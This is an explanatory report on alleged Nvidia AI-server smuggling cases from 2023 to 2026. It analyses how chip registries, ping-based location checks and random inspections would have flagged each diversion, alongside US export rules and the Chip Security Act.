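# What chip tracking would have revealed in the AI chip smuggling cases of 2023 to 2026

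## What is AI chip diversion, and which cases are on record?

AI chip diversion means sending an export-controlled chip to a place or user other than the one the buyer declared or the authorities permitted. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors used to train and run AI models, and the American company Nvidia designed most of those in the known cases. Server makers usually mount eight GPUs in one machine, so a smuggler normally has to move a whole server, which weighs more than 100 kilograms and has its own serial number.

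Prosecutors in the United States, Singapore and Taiwan have charged people with lying about where AI servers would end up, and investigators are looking into at least one much larger set of purchases. Meanwhile, researchers and legislators have proposed ways of tracking chips, including a registry of who holds each one, remote location checks and data centre inspections. We can test those proposals against the cases because, if the charges are right, each case involves a scheme that someone actually ran. Most of what the public knows about the cases comes from indictments, which give the prosecutors' side. A guilty plea is an admission only by the person who makes it, so co-defendants can still contest the same facts.

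### Which chips the United States restricts

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers and enforces export controls, introduced the controls on 7 October 2022 in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). BIS argued that China was using advanced chips to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, analyse battlefields and monitor its citizens. The rule required a licence to export a chip to China if both its computing speed and the speed of its links to other chips reached set thresholds. Nvidia's A100 and H100 reached both. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links, and sold them legally in China for about a year.

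The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed that gap with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which dropped the test on links and relied mainly on total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The main threshold is 4,800, with a lower one for chips that pack their computing power densely, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences as well. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, including the B200 and B300, are far above the main threshold.

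Nvidia then designed a much weaker chip, the H20, for China. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) estimates that it has about a sixth of the power of Nvidia's H200 and describes it as the previous upper limit of what Chinese firms could legally buy.

The H200 is now a partial exception. On 8 December 2025, President Donald Trump announced that Nvidia could ship it to "approved customers" in China, according to the ArentFox Schiff law firm memo *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) followed in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS now reviews such applications case by case instead of presuming it will deny them. The conditions in the Federal Register include a limit on shipments of a product to China and Macau, which may not exceed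 half of what goes to customers in the United States. The Chinese recipient must also screen its customers and prevent unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Before they reach China, the chips must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, which Tang and Tran explain lets the government collect a 25 per cent tariff.

So an H200 is no longer contraband just because it is in China. Shipping one there without a licence broke the rules in 2024 and 2025, and it still does. The Wire China noted that on the day of Trump's announcement, the Justice Department revealed it had uncovered an operation smuggling Nvidia chips to China.

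### Why a shipment to Malaysia often needed no licence

Under US law, an export is a shipment out of the United States. A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, for example from Malaysia to China. A transfer within a country is a change of user or use inside one foreign country, such as a sale by one Malaysian data-centre company to another. Any of these can require a licence from BIS. Re-exports and transfers can require one even when every party is foreign and the chip has never been in the United States. Factories in Taiwan make most of Nvidia's chips, but the foreign direct product rule extends US jurisdiction to goods that foreign factories make with American technology.

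Until November 2026, the export regulations did not bar a data centre in Malaysia from renting time on restricted chips to a company in China. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network fell outside the regulations, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein.

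For physical shipments, the need for a licence depended on the destination and on the buyer's ownership. Shipments to China needed one from the start, and the 2023 revision added a long list of other countries, but not Malaysia or Singapore. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that, since 17 November 2023, a seller has also needed a licence for any buyer with its headquarters or ultimate parent company in China, in another country under a US arms embargo, or in Macau. This requirement applies wherever the buyer itself is located, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig (2026) gives Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates as examples.

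Suppose three hypothetical companies in Kuala Lumpur each order H100 servers in 2024. The first, a Malaysian telephone company, needs no licence. The second, the Malaysian subsidiary of a Shanghai firm, needs one. The third is a front company, which buys in its own name for a hidden customer, in this case one in Shanghai. That sale also needs a licence, but the order looks identical to the telephone company's. An honest seller therefore sees no reason to apply, BIS has no application to examine, and the seller ships the servers relying on the buyer's word. A false statement about the end user, the party that will actually use the hardware, thus removes the only point at which an official would have reviewed the deal before the goods moved.

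The rules became less clear in 2025. In January BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, but in May it announced that it would not enforce the rule. Exporters then asked whether the ownership test, which the Diffusion Rule had incorporated, was still in force. BIS answered on 31 May 2026 that it was and had been all along. A seller who shipped to a Chinese-owned buyer in Singapore in the intervening year might argue that the rules were unclear, but that would not help anyone whose servers went on to China, because sending them there required a licence throughout.

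### The licence rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect three days later. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, countries that BIS says "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Re-exports to these countries and transfers within them also need a licence, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. BIS also warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system.

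The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), focuses on the other half of the rule, which narrows the earlier freedom to rent chips. Sellers now need a licence if they know that chips will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or parents in China, Macau or the embargoed countries. That is the processing power of about 760 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers. Data centres already above that threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes the 90 days as a grace period for companies with pending chip sales, but the rule gives it to the data centres. In the rule, BIS also makes claims about the legality of earlier rental arrangements, and Morrison Foerster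 calls those claims contestable.

The Commerce Department was under pressure at the time. *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, linked the rule to earlier reporting that the department had deliberately ignored smuggling.

The Kuala Lumpur front company's supplier now has to apply, and an official can ask who will use the servers and where. The exemption for companies headquartered in the United States may be a weak point, because a front company can be headquartered there too, and prosecutors in Florida say that one was. The shipments in the prosecutions below all predate the rule.

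### One server, six steps

Suppose the hidden customer is an AI company in Shenzhen in 2024. Nvidia designs the chips, a factory in Taiwan makes them, and a server maker such as Super Micro, of California, builds eight of them into a server. The server maker sells the server directly or through a reseller. Getting it into use at the Shenzhen company takes six steps: order, sale, export, storage, onward shipment and first power-on.

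A broker finds a company willing to lend its name, and that company places the order. It falsely tells the seller that it will install the server in a data centre near Kuala Lumpur. Because no hardware has moved yet, the only evidence of the lie is about the buyer, such as who owns it, whether it has a data centre, and whether it does any business at all. In the Florida case, prosecutors say the company buying the GPUs, Janford Realtor, had never completed a real-estate deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026).

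When a server is sold, the seller checks the buyer, issues an invoice and records which serial numbers went to whom. In a diversion case, that record correctly identifies the server but names the wrong user. These checks depend heavily on the seller's own staff, and in the Super Micro case the defendants include a co-founder of the server maker and the former general manager of its Taiwan office.

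The server is then exported with a declaration that names a destination and a recipient. A customs officer who opened the crate would find the server described in the paperwork, on its way to the address listed there. EconoTimes reports that the shipments in a Los Angeles case were labeled for Malaysia or Singapore, and that their paperwork appeared valid when they left the United States.

Storage may last days or months. While the server is in a warehouse or at the declared data centre, people can change its box, labels or serial number sticker, and inspectors may visit. A server in a crate has no power or network connection, so outsiders can learn about it only from documents or by going to look. The order of the steps varies. In a Houston case, prosecutors allege that the storage and relabelling took place in a US warehouse before export.

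The server is then shipped from Malaysia to China. Moving goods through a third country on the way to their real destination is called transshipment. It is lawful in itself, and ports like Singapore depend on it. But re-exporting an H100 to China without a licence is unlawful, and no American official is at the port to check for one. The Super Micro indictment describes boxes without identifying marks.

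Finally, engineers in Shenzhen install the server and switch it on. Until then, the hidden customer cannot use the machine, and its chips cannot respond to a signal from outside. The first power-on may come months after the false order.

The server can also stay in Malaysia while the Shenzhen company uses it over the internet, in which case there is no onward shipment to detect. Whether that counts as diversion depends on what the buyer declared, who really owned the buyer, and which rules applied at the time.

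### The cases

EconoTimes counted 14 defendants in five US prosecutions. It reported guilty pleas, judgments and one decision that excluded key evidence, but linked few of these outcomes to a particular case. The table lists the four US prosecutions for which EconoTimes described the chips' route, the cases in Singapore and Taiwan, and the investigation of Megaspeed, a large buyer of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Each status is dated, and a case that shows only charges may have progressed since then.

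Reports sometimes give different dates for the same event. The dates of the Super Micro indictment are the firmest. Prosecutors filed it under seal in Manhattan on 17 March 2026 and the court unsealed it two days later, according to the docket details in *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that police had arrested two of the three defendants and that the third, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, was a fugitive. One of those arrested, the contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, later pleaded guilty to four counts. China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026) puts the plea on 8 October, AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) cites a court filing from the following day, and EconoTimes dates the plea agreement to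 12 November. The table uses 8 October, when Sun entered the plea in court. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

The amounts should not be added up because they measure different things. The Super Micro figure is the value of the servers that prosecutors say the defendants conspired to divert, and the Tampa figure is money that prosecutors traced from China. The $12 billion that Johnson cites for Megaspeed covers all its reported deals with Nvidia, and only some of those chips may have gone to China. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for records of how officials handled the Megaspeed investigation.

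| Case | Public since | Alleged value or quantity | Alleged route | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore servers | February 2025 | About $390 million | Singapore to Malaysia; final destination unclear | Fraud charges against three men (February 2025) |
| Los Angeles | August 2025 | Tens of millions of dollars | United States to China, with labels for Malaysia or Singapore | Charges against two people (August 2025) |
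| Tampa (Janford Realtor) | November 2025 | $3.9 million in payments from China | United States to China through Malaysia and Thailand | Charges against four people (November 2025) |
| Houston (Operation Gatekeeper) | December 2025 | At least $160 million | US warehouse, new labels, then China | Guilty pleas by one man and his company (October 2025); charges against two others (December 2025) |
| Super Micro | March 2026 | About $2.5 billion | Server maker to a buyer in Southeast Asia, then China | Sun: guilty plea (8 October 2026), sentencing due 8 September 2027. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw: not-guilty plea, court date 3 May 2027. Chang: at large (December 2026) |
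| Keelung, Taiwan | August 2026 | 74 of 130 B300 servers | Into China | Indictment of nine people (24 August 2026) |
| Megaspeed | October 2025 | $12 billion in reported deals, part of it in question | Southeast Asia, possibly then China | Investigation only (November 2026) |

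## What can a chip registry or a location check see?

The paperwork for a diverted server usually misstates only who will use it or where. To expose the lie, someone has to compare the paperwork with independent evidence. A mismatch gives them a reason to investigate, but it does not prove a crime.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate ten ways of gathering that evidence. They think US authorities or private firms could introduce all ten within about a year. Most of the debate about tracking concerns some version of three designs: a chip registry, a ping-based location check and an identity inspection. None of the three works well alone. The location check and the inspection both need the registry's list of which chips should be where, and that list contains only what people have declared.

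### The chip registry

A chip registry records each chip's identity, holder and declared site, and the parties update it whenever the chip changes hands. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, 2024) lists the likely contents: a serial number or other unique identifier, the company that bought the chip, and the site or country where the buyer has installed it.

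Sellers' own records already cover the first buyer, but not later resales. Avellar and Grunewald describe a market in which Nvidia sells some chips directly and others through server makers and a few large distributors, which supply small resellers scattered around the world. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) proposed that BIS use its existing powers to require notification of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip.

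A registry can reveal contradictions in what companies report. If a reseller reports selling 50 servers to a company in Kuala Lumpur and the company reports receiving 20, at least one report is wrong. Two companies may both claim the same chip. A firm with no known data centre may register 95 eight-chip H100 servers, which together can draw roughly a megawatt of power, at the address of a small office. These contradictions can appear early, while the parties are still filing paperwork for the order, sale or export.

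A careful liar can avoid creating inconsistencies in a chip registry. Suppose the Kuala Lumpur front company registers its servers at a real data centre and doesn't report it when they leave for Shenzhen. The registry would remain consistent but wrong until somebody checked the site. Registration is still useful because it commits the company to a specific location that can be checked.

US law covers foreign resellers, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that a registry of re-exports would need cooperation from resellers and governments that may not give it. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where every chip is supposed to be, however often the chip changes hands. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party.

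### The ping-based location check

A location check has to establish which chip is responding and how far away it can be. The chip proves its identity through a process called attestation. Each of Nvidia's recent data-centre GPUs contains a unique secret key. A verifier sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs the number with its key, and the verifier checks the signature against a certificate the manufacturer issued for that key. Anyone can move a serial number sticker from one server to another, but copying the key would require extracting it from the silicon.

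Timing settles the distance. A landmark server, which stands at a known place such as a data centre in Singapore, sends the random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. In that time the signal covers the distance between server and chip twice, once in each direction. No signal travels faster than light, so twice the distance cannot exceed the speed of light multiplied by the round-trip time. Dividing by two gives the bound:

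distance ≤ (speed of light × round-trip time) / 2

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond (ms). If a signed reply reaches the Singapore landmark after 3 ms, the signal has travelled at most 900 km there and back, so the chip is within about 450 km. That range includes Singapore, Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, a return trip of 5,200 km, so a chip there cannot reply in under about 17 ms. The southern tip of Hainan, a Chinese island province, is closer, about 2,000 km away. A reply in under 13 ms therefore rules out both Hainan and the Chinese mainland.

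These figures use the speed of light in a vacuum because no equipment the chip's holder buys can send a signal faster. A genuine 3 ms reply therefore comes from within 450 km. Light in optical fibre is about a third slower, so a real reply from Shenzhen would take 26 ms or more.

One landmark in Singapore cannot distinguish a chip in Kuala Lumpur from one in Singapore. Several landmarks, each with its own circle, can narrow the area. A technical outline that builds on the IAPS paper and shares its title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes the method. Each landmark would ping the chip repeatedly, typically 20 times, and keep the fastest reply, since congestion can only add delay. It would then convert that reply time into a distance, using a curve based on how long messages between landmarks normally take. The outline cites experiments that located machines to within about 100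 km, using 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States.

The curve is more precise than the speed-of-light bound, but unlike the bound, a faster connection can fool it. The curve reflects ordinary internet speeds, so a smuggler with an unusually direct private line could make a chip seem nearer than it is.

GPS is an unreliable way to locate chips, though it looks simpler. IAPS notes that anyone can fake its signals with equipment costing about $200, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that the signals often fail to get through data centre walls.

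### Why a slow reply proves little

If the reply takes 40 ms, the chip could be anywhere within 6,000 km of the landmark, including Singapore, Shenzhen or Tokyo. Even a chip near the landmark can take this long to reply if the line is congested or its internet provider sends local traffic through another country. The server's ordinary processor also adds delay by passing messages to and from the GPU, which usually cannot communicate with the landmark directly. Each extra millisecond, whatever its cause, adds 150 km to the possible distance.

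A smuggler can add delay to a chip's reply but cannot remove it. Routing the reply through a distant relay only enlarges the circle within which the chip could be, which doesn't help a smuggler show that it is in Malaysia. The check therefore puts the burden on the holder to produce a fast reply. Persistently slow replies show only that the holder has failed to confirm the declared site. The technical outline recommends comparing measurements over hours or days before treating a chip as suspicious, because network problems sometimes slow replies too.

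A forged reply is dangerous when it arrives fast enough to make a chip seem closer than it is. If the processor that relays the GPU's messages could copy the GPU's key, a smuggler could leave a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur to reply for a chip in Shenzhen. An attacker who took over a landmark server could falsify the times. IAPS thinks that combining the check with a registry would make large-scale forgery too difficult for most smugglers without a state behind them. Smugglers might still turn to other methods.

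### Why silence matters more than distance

A chip can answer a ping only when it has power and a network connection. It has neither during export, storage and onward shipment, and Avellar and Grunewald accept that the method would miss any diversion in transit. A battery-powered tracker hidden in the crate would work during those stages, but it is a tool for investigators who already suspect a shipment.

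If the front company's servers spend three weeks in their crates at a warehouse near Kuala Lumpur and then leave for Shenzhen, no landmark receives a reply during that time because they are switched off. If engineers in Shenzhen then switch the servers on but block the landmarks' messages at the firewall, the GPUs run normally and the landmarks still receive no reply. IAPS stresses that the method lets chip owners prove where their chips are, but does not let anyone track a chip against its owner's will.

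A location check cannot distinguish the stolen servers from legitimate servers that are still in their crates because the data centre is late, since neither replies. A missing reply is a warning sign only if a rule sets a deadline for the first reply and a registry lists the chips that should have replied.

Whether the flag comes in time then depends largely on the deadline. Suppose servers arrive on 1 March and each must reply within 60 days, by 30 April. If the smugglers ship them to China on 20 March, the flag comes about six weeks too late, but if they keep them in the warehouse until June, it comes a month before the servers leave. A shorter deadline would flag more smugglers before they ship the servers, but also more honest buyers whose buildings were not ready.

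### The identity inspection

In an identity inspection, inspectors visit the declared site, choose servers at random, switch them on and require the GPUs to prove their identity by attestation. The inspectors need a list of the servers that should be there. Each server they choose either produces a valid proof or fails without explanation.

Attestation is stricter than reading labels. Avellar and Grunewald, whose basic inspection relies on serial numbers and inventory records, say that forgers may be able to copy the numbers. They suggest screening with labels first, then confirming with attestation, which takes more time. A dummy server, a non-working replica meant to fool inspectors, can carry a perfect label but has no chip that can sign the inspectors' random number.

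Inspectors do not have to test every machine. Let f be the share of servers missing and n the number tested. A randomly chosen server is present with probability 1 − f, so all n are present with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one missing server is therefore:

1 − (1 − f)^n

If half the servers are gone, five tests have a 97 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If a tenth are gone, ten tests have a 65 per cent chance and 29 tests have a 95 per cent chance. If only one in a hundred is gone, it takes about 300 tests to reach 95 per cent. These figures assume that inspectors could pick the same server twice. Excluding servers already tested improves the odds slightly. With ten servers missing out of 100, it raises the chance of success in ten tests from 65 to 67 per cent.

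The number of tests needed depends on the share of servers missing and hardly at all on the size of the site, so 29 tests work about as well among 10,000 servers as among 1,000. Inspections are therefore good at detecting large-scale diversion. If 74 of a company's 130 servers were missing, the numbers in the Taiwanese indictment, five tests would detect the diversion more than 98 per cent of the time.

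The formula applies only if the inspectors choose which servers to check and the operator can't swap genuine ones into the racks during the inspection. Advance notice is also a risk, because an operator with a week's warning can borrow machines from elsewhere. A buyer abroad can refuse to let inspectors in, though refusing access to a site that the buyer itself declared would be a warning sign.

An inspection shows the state of a site on one day. Servers that are still there pass, even if they will be moved the next morning. Inspectors can notice a problem before the servers leave if the site does not match the declaration, for example if they expect a working data centre and find sealed crates in a warehouse. Otherwise, they find the problem only after the servers have gone.

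Avellar and Grunewald consider site visits effective but too expensive for routine use, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. As one cheaper substitute, they propose picking chips at random from a registry and asking their owners to send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate, perhaps within 24 to 48 hours. They argue that this would not disrupt data centres much, because in a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at a US supercomputing centre, operators already replaced about 0.45 per cent of them each year. CSET judges ping checks more robust than mail-in and video inspections, and recommends following up leads from the pings with physical inspections.

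The table shows what each design can reveal when a server is on its way to a hidden customer in China.

| Step | Chip registry | Ping-based location check | Identity inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Conflicts with the buyer's earlier declarations | Nothing | Nothing |
| Sale | Which chips went to which declared holder and site | Nothing | Nothing |
| Export | Conflicts with the customs papers | Nothing | Nothing |
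| Storage | Only the changes that someone reports | Nothing, until a first reply is overdue | Whether the sampled servers are present and genuine |
| Onward shipment | Nothing, unless someone reports it | Nothing, until a first reply is overdue | Missing servers, on a later visit to the declared site |
| First power-on | Nothing by itself | No fast reply from near the declared site | Missing servers at the declared site |

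### What exists in December 2026

Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported a successful demonstration of the timing method on Nvidia's H100 chips, with rented Google cloud servers as landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald call the H100 prototype rudimentary. The participants were willing, so the demonstration is little evidence of how well the method would work against people determined to cheat.

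Nvidia has since built its own version, called Fleet Intelligence. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software combines server data with communication delays to assess whether chips are where they should be, and that it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Data centre operators could originally choose whether to use it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use it, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026) adds that Nvidia will send inspectors for on-site checks. A new compliance chief will report to chief executive Jensen Huang and the board, according to Stanciuc's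 *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (2026).

The announcement is a change of position. Transformer reported that Huang said in 2025 there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, he acknowledged that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

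Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no start date. It also reports CSET's estimate that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 km) at best, which is more than enough to tell Malaysia from China. Coverage is a bigger concern, because a front company that claims to be a telephone operator or a property developer is not a neocloud, and a smuggler's customer in Shenzhen has no reason to install the software. The check would help only if Nvidia knew which servers should be reporting and followed up when they did not. Nvidia would also be policing its own customers. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that a BIS-certified third party run the landmark servers.

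Cost is probably not the main obstacle to ping checks. In 2024 IAPS estimated that a simple system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald give a higher estimate of under $1 million to develop the firmware, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. That range corresponds to 100 to 500 servers at roughly $25,000 each, the numbers Transformer reported. Spread over 100,000 GPUs, even the top of the range comes to $125 per GPU a year, a tiny fraction of a GPU's price. CSET, which gives more weight to the method's shortcomings, describes the cost as feasible but "non-trivial".

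### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of chip tracking. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced a House version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. On 28 June, Huizenga proposed adding a version of the text to the annual defence bill (Huizenga 2026, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*).

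Under that text, the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify whether the chip has gone illegally to China or another destination of concern. Commerce would choose the method, which could be periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site, ping-based checks through a trusted landmark server, or anything else that gives "significant confidence". It could also accept periodic statements from a trusted company, normally one headquartered in the United States, that all the chips under its control are accounted for. The amendment calls these statements "attestations", but they involve no cryptographic proof from the chip. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and buyers.

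An audit that compares stickers with a list would satisfy the bill, and so would a ping check on every chip, but the two would catch very different schemes. The registry is also optional: Commerce "may" keep a record of each chip's location and current end user. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-lawyer, argues that the record should be compulsory and objects that the bill describes audits as "periodic" without requiring them to be random or at short notice. This matters because the sampling formula depends on the audits being a surprise.

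The June amendment is also weaker than the March committee text that Rehman quotes. The March text required the final rule to include a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was where it should be, whereas under the June amendment the rule "may include" that duty. Without it, a company could record an overdue reply and not tell BIS.

The amendment does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a geofence or any physical change to the hardware. It exempts chips inside the United States, including any that an American front company holds there. Commerce could waive the requirements if, among other conditions, it found that they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness.

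The industry has fought the bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said tracking was feasible, though never in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Nvidia now plans to require some customers to use ping-based software, so it is hard to argue that this method is infeasible. The industry also argues that foreign buyers will distrust chips with tracking features and turn to Chinese suppliers, an argument that does not depend on whether the technology works.

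The government's costs would be small. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (Congressional Budget Office, 2026) estimates that BIS would need the equivalent of ten more full-time employees, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. That figure leaves out what chip companies would spend on the mechanisms. The small staff increase also suggests that BIS would have few people to follow up on flags.

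Congress has moved quickly since the summer. By July, lawmakers were trying to add the Chip Security Act and two other export control bills to the defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the measures (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed and expected the defence package within days. The final wording may differ from the June amendment, but if it keeps the one-year deadline and the president signs the bill in December 2026, Commerce would have until December 2027 to impose a mechanism.

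### How to test the designs against the cases

No law required any of the three designs when the servers in the known cases changed hands. Testing a design against a case therefore means assuming that it was in force at the time of the sale, that the chips could run the necessary software, and that the people involved behaved as prosecutors say they did. The test is whether the design would have raised a flag before the chips left for China, afterwards or never. In cases where the facts are only alleged, the result depends on those allegations being true.

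A flag has to come from evidence that the tracking design would have produced at the time. The messages, payments and witnesses that investigators found later don't count, because they make almost any false declaration look obvious. A registry entry that names a plausible company at a plausible address is not a flag, even if a court later finds that the company was a front.

If a flag comes before the chips leave, officials can still ask for a seizure, or the seller can refuse to release the next batch. If it comes afterwards, the hardware is probably beyond recovery, but the flag can still identify the buyer and stop repeat orders, which matters in a scheme that runs for many months. Any answer that depends on the deadline for a first reply has to state the number of days it assumes, because no law has set that deadline.

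It also matters who receives the flag. In several cases the defendants include people who worked for the seller or controlled the buyer, and they could have ignored or explained away a flag sent to them. The test assumes that BIS or an independent body keeps the registry, runs the landmarks and chooses the servers for inspection. The answer may be different if the seller does these things itself.

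A buyer could pass every check by installing its servers where it promised and renting them to a hidden customer over the internet. The registry would list the correct location, the pings would come back fast, and inspectors would find every machine in its rack. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore that could be serving an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China.

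## Would tracking have exposed the dummy servers in the Super Micro case?

Prosecutors in the Super Micro case say that billions of dollars' worth of servers went to a buyer in Southeast Asia and that most of them continued to China. Inspectors found boxed machines with Super Micro's packaging and serial numbers in the buyer's warehouse, but the indictment says these were dummy servers.

Whoever built the replicas expected an inspector to compare labels with a list, and that check would have shown nothing wrong. Nor would a registry built on the buyer's own statements. Three other checks could have exposed the scheme: asking where the buyer would get the electricity, switching on one machine, or noticing that thousands of servers had never replied to a ping. These checks would have worked at different times, and the defendants could have prepared for each.

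### What Sun has admitted and what Liaw denies

Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro in 1993 and joined its board in 2023, according to AsiaOne. He was also its senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in the company's Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The main official account is the Department of Justice's March 2026 press release, *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. It lists three charges against each man: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods out of the United States and to defraud the government. The first carries up to 20 years in prison and the others up to five years each.

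In October 2026 Sun pleaded guilty to four counts under a deal with prosecutors (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Three of the counts match the March charges, and the fourth is conspiring to obstruct justice. Nobody has disclosed whether the deal requires him to cooperate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

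Sun has therefore admitted that he agreed with others to send servers to China illegally. His plea does not prove that Liaw was one of them, or show which details of the indictment Sun accepts. Even after the plea, AsiaOne cited the indictment, not Sun, for the claims that he staged dummy servers and lied to a Commerce Department officer.

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena* (Rubenfeld, 2026) reports that in June the court postponed his trial to March 2027, after his lawyer told it that a grand jury had subpoenaed Super Micro and that the company's response might include documents useful to the defence. Chang has not appeared in court.

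Super Micro's chief executive, Charles Liang, says the men deceived the company too. In August the company said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme.

A jury could acquit Liaw even if it believed that the servers went to China. The test of tracking depends instead on whether the servers moved as prosecutors say. Sun's plea makes their account of the movements more likely, though it doesn't settle every detail.

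### The route to China

Prosecutors say two of the seller's own people, Liaw and Chang, helped arrange the orders, whereas a front company normally deceives the seller. The two allegedly worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives of a Southeast Asian company, called Company-1 in the indictment, what to buy. The group allegedly used encrypted messaging apps to discuss how many servers Company-1 should order and where in China to send them.

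The servers contained Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips. Super Micro often assembled them in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1 in Southeast Asia. Up to that point the servers went where the paperwork said. Company-1 then allegedly had a logistics firm repack them in unmarked boxes and send them to China. Prosecutors say Super Micro approved the sales because the defendants and Company-1's executives had supplied false documents naming Company-1 as the end user. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro had a licence to send the servers to China.

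Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026) cites unnamed people who identify Company-1 as OBON Corp, a Bangkok company central to Thailand's national AI effort, and the Chinese technology group Alibaba as one of several final customers. Quartz (2026) notes that the indictment mentions neither company and that US authorities have not publicly accused either of wrongdoing. Alibaba says it has no business relationship with Super Micro, OBON or the brokers, and has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. If Company-1 is in Thailand, the licence rule of November 2026 would now cover sales to it.

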